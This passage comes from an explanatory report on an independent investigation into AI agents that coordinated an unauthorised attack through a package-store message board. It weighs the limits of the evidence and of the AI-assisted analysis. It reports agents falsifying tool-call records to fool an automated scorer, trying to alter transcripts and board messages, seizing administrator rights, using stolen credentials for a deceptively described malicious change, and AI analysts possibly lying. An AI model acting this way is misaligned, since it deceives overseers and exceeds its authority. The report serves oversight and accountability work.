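Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90 per cent of it. The second figure is lower because a set can include an agent but be missing transcripts of some of what it did.

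Both estimates are reasonable, but 100 messages leave some uncertainty. By the method used earlier for planted events, agents outside the set could have written as many as 4.7 per cent of the messages, and the transcripts could be missing the writing of about 13 per cent. An AI agent did the matching, and any false matches would make coverage look higher than it was.

Like any comparison of two recorders, the test can't detect activity that both missed. It also starts from the board, so it can't measure coverage of messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store. Suppose the transcripts contained none of the rest. Coverage of all communication through the store would then be:

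0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 88 per cent

That would still be good coverage, but some agents also exchanged information outside the package store, including through datasets on Hugging Face. Based on the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues think this was a small minority of the communication.

### Resets, early endings and missing times

Some of the actions are missing from the transcripts because of container resets. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. A reset returned the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of the transcript, but left messages already on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had lost part of its record this way. In its reasoning, the agent mentions finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

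A separate estimate, based on how often resets happened and how long they lasted, put the loss at 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. That is consistent with the sample and doesn't depend on matching messages.

Other transcripts seem to end too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board half an hour to three and a half hours after the transcripts of their probable authors stopped. A background program posted the last of these, so that agent may have already finished, but Wijk and colleagues think it was probably still running.

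Many transcripts also end at almost the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not discover why. The transcripts alone can't show whether the agents stopped or only the recording did. Messages about the attack dropped sharply at around the same time, which suggests that most of the agents had stopped.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An investigator could therefore see the order of one agent's actions, but not whether they came before or after another agent's. To estimate the missing times, Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for instance from a web server's reply, and assigned evenly spaced times to the steps between those moments.

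In a hypothetical example, an agent learns at step 100 that it is 10:00 and at step 160 that it is 10:30. The method places step 120 at 10:10. If the agent had spent the first 25 minutes waiting for one slow command, the correct time would be about 10:27. A reader relying on the estimate might then think the agent had acted before another agent that it was copying.

The method was usually much more accurate than that. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, but 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. These tests overrepresent parts of the record with many known times, so errors are probably larger near the start or end of a transcript. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The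 report's charts label their times as reconstructed, as a faithful display should.

### Records that agents falsified

Agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot. A hash chain would have protected these false entries along with the true ones.

The agents said they wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. They did not seem interested in deceiving human investigators, but Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, points out that people might review the same transcripts. The team discovered the false records on its second-to-last day.

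An AI classifier found 96 affected transcripts but missed several cases the investigators knew about, so the true number is probably higher. Subtler falsification might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment, some intermediate cases should have turned up, and none did. This is reasonable, but the argument would be stronger if the classifier had found all the crude cases.

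Some agents also tried to change their transcripts afterwards. The transcripts did not come from the logs the agents could reach inside their containers, and the investigators saw no successful attempts. Keeping the main record outside the containers seems to have worked during this period.

The message board's record is less certain to be intact. Agents tried to edit and delete messages, and the transcripts contain no successful attempt. But agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. An outside witness with a root from 13 July could have settled whether anyone changed the earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues think a significant alteration is unlikely because agents had little reason to make one, but they can't rule it out.

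### Investigators who had to rely on AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of these searches.

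Wijk and colleagues describe several kinds of error:

- While preparing a chart, one AI analyst left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified records altogether.
- A classifier could not reliably tell attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

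The AI analysts also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. One attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project, with a description that made the change look innocent. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

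Small changes in a definition could also shift the numbers a lot. The final classifier found that at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were about 50 per cent. Either figure could mislead someone who saw it on a dashboard without its definition.

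More troublingly, the AI analysts may have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, where its instances cooperated with other agents on work they knew was unauthorised. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but doubt they would have detected any. Having a model from another company repeat part of the work would have been a useful check, though two models can miss the same things.

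The investigators checked the most important claims by hand where they could. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", but he thinks it established the overall course of events. He is also fairly confident about broad patterns in the agents' reasoning, such as how they thought about helping each other and whether they knew their actions were unwanted. These conclusions draw on many transcripts, so one bad summary is unlikely to overturn them. The details of any single episode are less certain, especially where nobody read enough of the transcript to check an AI analyst's account.

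### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It also supplied all the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

METR had proposed much wider access for such cases. Its July proposal, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, included running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model and barred even its own researchers from using it, so the investigators couldn't replay any of its decisions. They had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written.

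Critics objected most strongly to the limited scope. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part, by which he meant the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, noted that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aviation systems despite similar concerns about trade secrets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that a six-day investigation that relied heavily on AI analysts was not a complete study.

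The objection about dates also applies to the evidence from the week the investigators studied. Agents gained control of the system holding the message board after 13 July but before OpenAI copied it. The transcripts that could show whether the agents altered earlier messages were outside the agreed scope, so the investigators could not check.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They still stand by their main claims. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and supplying the larger dataset, without which they would have missed much of what happened.

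A statement about redactions helps readers judge what a report leaves out, as a coverage statement does for a log, but they have to trust the people who wrote it. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed terms with four outside assessors for a new round of evaluations. Mother Jones criticises the terms for giving OpenAI too much control over access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI may ask one of the assessors, Apollo Research, to remove confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how each removal weakens its conclusions.
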